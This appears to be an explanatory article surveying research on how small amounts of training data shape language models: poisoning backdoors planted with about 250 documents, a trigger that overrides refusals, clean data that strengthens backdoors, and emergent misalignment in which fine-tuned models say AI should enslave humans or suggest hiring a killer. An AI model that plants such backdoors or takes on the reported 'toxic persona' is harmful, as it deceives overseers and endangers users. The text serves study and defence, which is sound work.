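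Choosing between two written options is also very different from what an AI system does when it works for several hours with tools. Tice and colleagues chose simple questions because their models couldn't handle anything more realistic. They also left out reinforcement learning, and their fine-tuning data dealt mostly with users asking for harmful things, not with an AI seeking power or avoiding shutdown. More relevant fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap between the models. The good examples also didn't protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general.

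### Damage or something learned?

In two cases, models learned a habit from harmful text but kept their general ability, which should have suffered if the text had damaged them. Adding 10% 4chan text raised the loss on ordinary web text only from 2.60 to 2.62, and moderate amounts improved scores on a test of general knowledge. The models trained on text about misbehaving AI at the very end of pre-training did as well on the seven general tests as the model trained on ordinary text.

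O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for facts but not for habits like these. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model can't work it out from the rest. A tendency to be rude doesn't depend on any particular document. The clean model in the 4chan experiment still scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity on ToxiGen, against 49.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text, so most of the toxicity remained even with nearly all the openly toxic text removed.

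This is still a hypothesis, and the results for text about AI only partly fit it, because filtering reduced misaligned choices by about a third. But good examples reduced them by much more, which supports the broader idea that a model needs to learn what to do as well as what to avoid.

Later training can change a model's behaviour without necessarily erasing what it learned before. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models drifted back towards the tendencies they had acquired in pre-training, more strongly when the models were larger and had trained on more text. They tested for this by fine-tuning their own models on another 728 million tokens of harmless questions and program code, and the models' choices stayed about the same as after the earlier fine-tuning. However, these models had trained on only about a quarter as many tokens as Llama 2, so the behaviour of a model trained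 on more text might be harder to change permanently.

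## Can a small amount of bad data change a model trained on trillions of tokens?

Experiments so far suggest that it can. A few hundred documents can give a model a hidden behaviour during pre-training, and a few thousand examples can change how a finished model behaves in general. The largest experiment on planted documents stopped at 260 billion tokens, so extending the result to trillions is an extrapolation.

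In some cases, a huge corpus protects a model by diluting the bad text in it. Dilution can fail, even when the bad examples are few, if they all teach the same thing and the rest of the text doesn't contradict them.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. One common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase (the trigger). Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in any test without the trigger.

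Researchers used to measure data-poisoning attacks by the share of the corpus that an attacker controls. An earlier study used 0.1%, which is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. If an attack's success depends on that share, a larger corpus is safer because the attacker has to supply more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, got about 20 tokens per parameter, so among these the larger ones also got more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data and ran each setup three times, making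 72 models in all. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing nonsense after the trigger.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents the larger models would have needed if the attack required a fixed share of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
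|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

In the largest corpus, about one token in 620,000 came from a planted document. The 13-billion-parameter model still learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest model did, after training on a similar number of planted documents.

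### Why the number of documents mattered

The amount of clean text made little difference even among models of the same size. Souly and colleagues tested this by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on a recipe or a court ruling changes the parameters, but it gives the model no example of the trigger followed by ordinary writing, so it doesn't directly counteract the planted behaviour. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

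This seems to conflict with the experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which a small model failed to learn invented biographies even when they made up a quarter of its training text. But the biographies contained a vast number of separate facts, whereas a backdoor of this kind is one simple rule. The rule takes up little storage and lowers the loss on every planted document, so a model may learn it even when it appears far less often.

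The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a trigger that overrode its refusals, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the outcome.

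The German backdoor slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text alone, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in. Bad documents might therefore do less lasting harm early in a long training run than near the end.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their largest corpus was about 1/84 the size of the one used for the K2 Team's 7B model.

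### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In some fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data has made a planted behaviour stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a kind of bird and gets a name long out of use. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for everyone else.

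The planted examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned answers depend on the name Michael or on the questions being about birds. The question takes up much more of the prompt than the name, so training mostly links the habit to birds, and it rarely appears on other topics. The clean examples include questions about birds that don't get old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the explanation.

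Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P is the number of planted examples and C the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean examples of an unrelated task, to 1, for clean examples of the same task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the habit to the task (a) and to the name (c). The next table uses the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500.

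| Planted examples | Clean examples | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000, same task | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated task | 3% |
| 50 | 100,000, same task | 3% |

In an experiment of this size, researchers planted a habit of answering in German. The rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72% as they added clean examples. Training for longer on the planted examples alone had no such effect. As the last row suggests, there was also a minimum number of planted examples, which was about 500 for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean examples.

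The formula doesn't explain everything, since a very large number of planted examples sometimes worked without any clean ones. The language experiments were also limited to fine-tuning two small models. A pre-training corpus contains plenty of text without the trigger, so it might provide a similar contrast, but Clarke and colleagues didn't test that.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general, without any trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. Even at 500 tokens per example, that would be only 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

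According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a rate of 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

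Fine-tuning the same model on secure code, the main control, didn't produce these answers. The flaws in the insecure code were therefore responsible, rather than fine-tuning or programming in general.

However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

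Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm, and they are harder to catch by eye.

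### A persona the model already had

A few thousand examples of bad car advice can't teach a model much about enslaving humanity. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had already learned to write like a villain, and that fine-tuning made this part of what it had learned more active.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then tested each one by steering, the method used to reduce toxicity in the 4chan experiment.

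Ten features had a clear effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their bad behaviour. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

This suggests why the effects of such narrow training spread. Making the persona more active is an easy way to lower the loss because it raises the probability of every bad answer in the fine-tuning set at once. It also makes the persona's other habits more likely.

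Wang and colleagues found further evidence using reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, without showing it any, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward contains very little information, so the model presumably drew on something it had already learned. One such model mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona before any harmful fine-tuning and compared its effect with that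 of random directions. This is stronger evidence than finding the persona in a model that is already misaligned.

### Not every model is affected

The effect is less common in open models, at least with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, running each test twice. They counted a model as affected if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code on 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected both times, and three others were affected once.

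Both of those models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected. But smaller models can be affected too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on different data.

The subject of the bad examples matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned by the same measure. That result is less surprising, because the test sentences also dealt with harm and safety, so the bad behaviour didn't have to generalise as far from the training examples.

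Newer models may be harder to affect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though the other six showed no consistent trend by age.

### Preventing it and reversing it

Developers can often prevent this misalignment by stopping fine-tuning earlier. ("Overtrained" in Schreiber and Goldstein's title means too much fine-tuning, not pre-training beyond the 20-token rule.) In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and was not yet measurably misaligned. Insecure code caused misalignment in seven runs, and in five of them the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment was measurable. Stopping early didn't work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

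A lower learning rate also reduced misalignment, just as it reduces forgetting. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while its misalignment fell by 76.5%.

A small amount of data can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the original problem had come from code. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

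Part of this apparent ease may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested a different model from Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but the earlier experiment is worth repeating with answers of matched length.

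A model may also seem fixed when it is still misaligned. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, removed misalignment from ordinary conversations. The bad behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the original training examples, so the harmless data had in effect turned a general problem into something like a backdoor.

### When does dilution work?

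Dilution works best against random damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on clean text. The rise followed

relative increase ≈ K × ε^a

where K and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Suppose that a is 1 and that corrupting 1% of the tokens raises perplexity by 10% (numbers invented for illustration). At 0.00016%, the share planted in the 13-billion-parameter model, the rise would be 0.0016%, far too small to notice. Yet at that share the backdoor worked fully, because all the planted documents taught the same rule.

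*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of planting comments that favoured one of two rivals, which could be companies or products. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for the favoured rival rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in the comments' share therefore increased the effect only about sixfold. Fine-tuning then removed much of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in this model and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion parameters.

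Good examples can also dilute the data that causes emergent misalignment, since they show the model behaving well in the same situations. Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the set. The toxic persona became more active at only 5%, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. (With the total fixed, these experiments can't separate the number of bad examples from their share.)

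When bad data appears in training also matters. The insecure code came at the end, as the viral posts did in the brain-rot study, so no further pre-training text followed to counteract it. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking data from the last stages of training, which is also more manageable than checking a pre-training corpus. Reading samples of a pre-training corpus is unlikely to turn up a few planted documents. If all the documents in the 260-billion-token corpus were about as long as the planted ones, someone who read 100,000 at random would have only a 15% chance of finding any of the 250.
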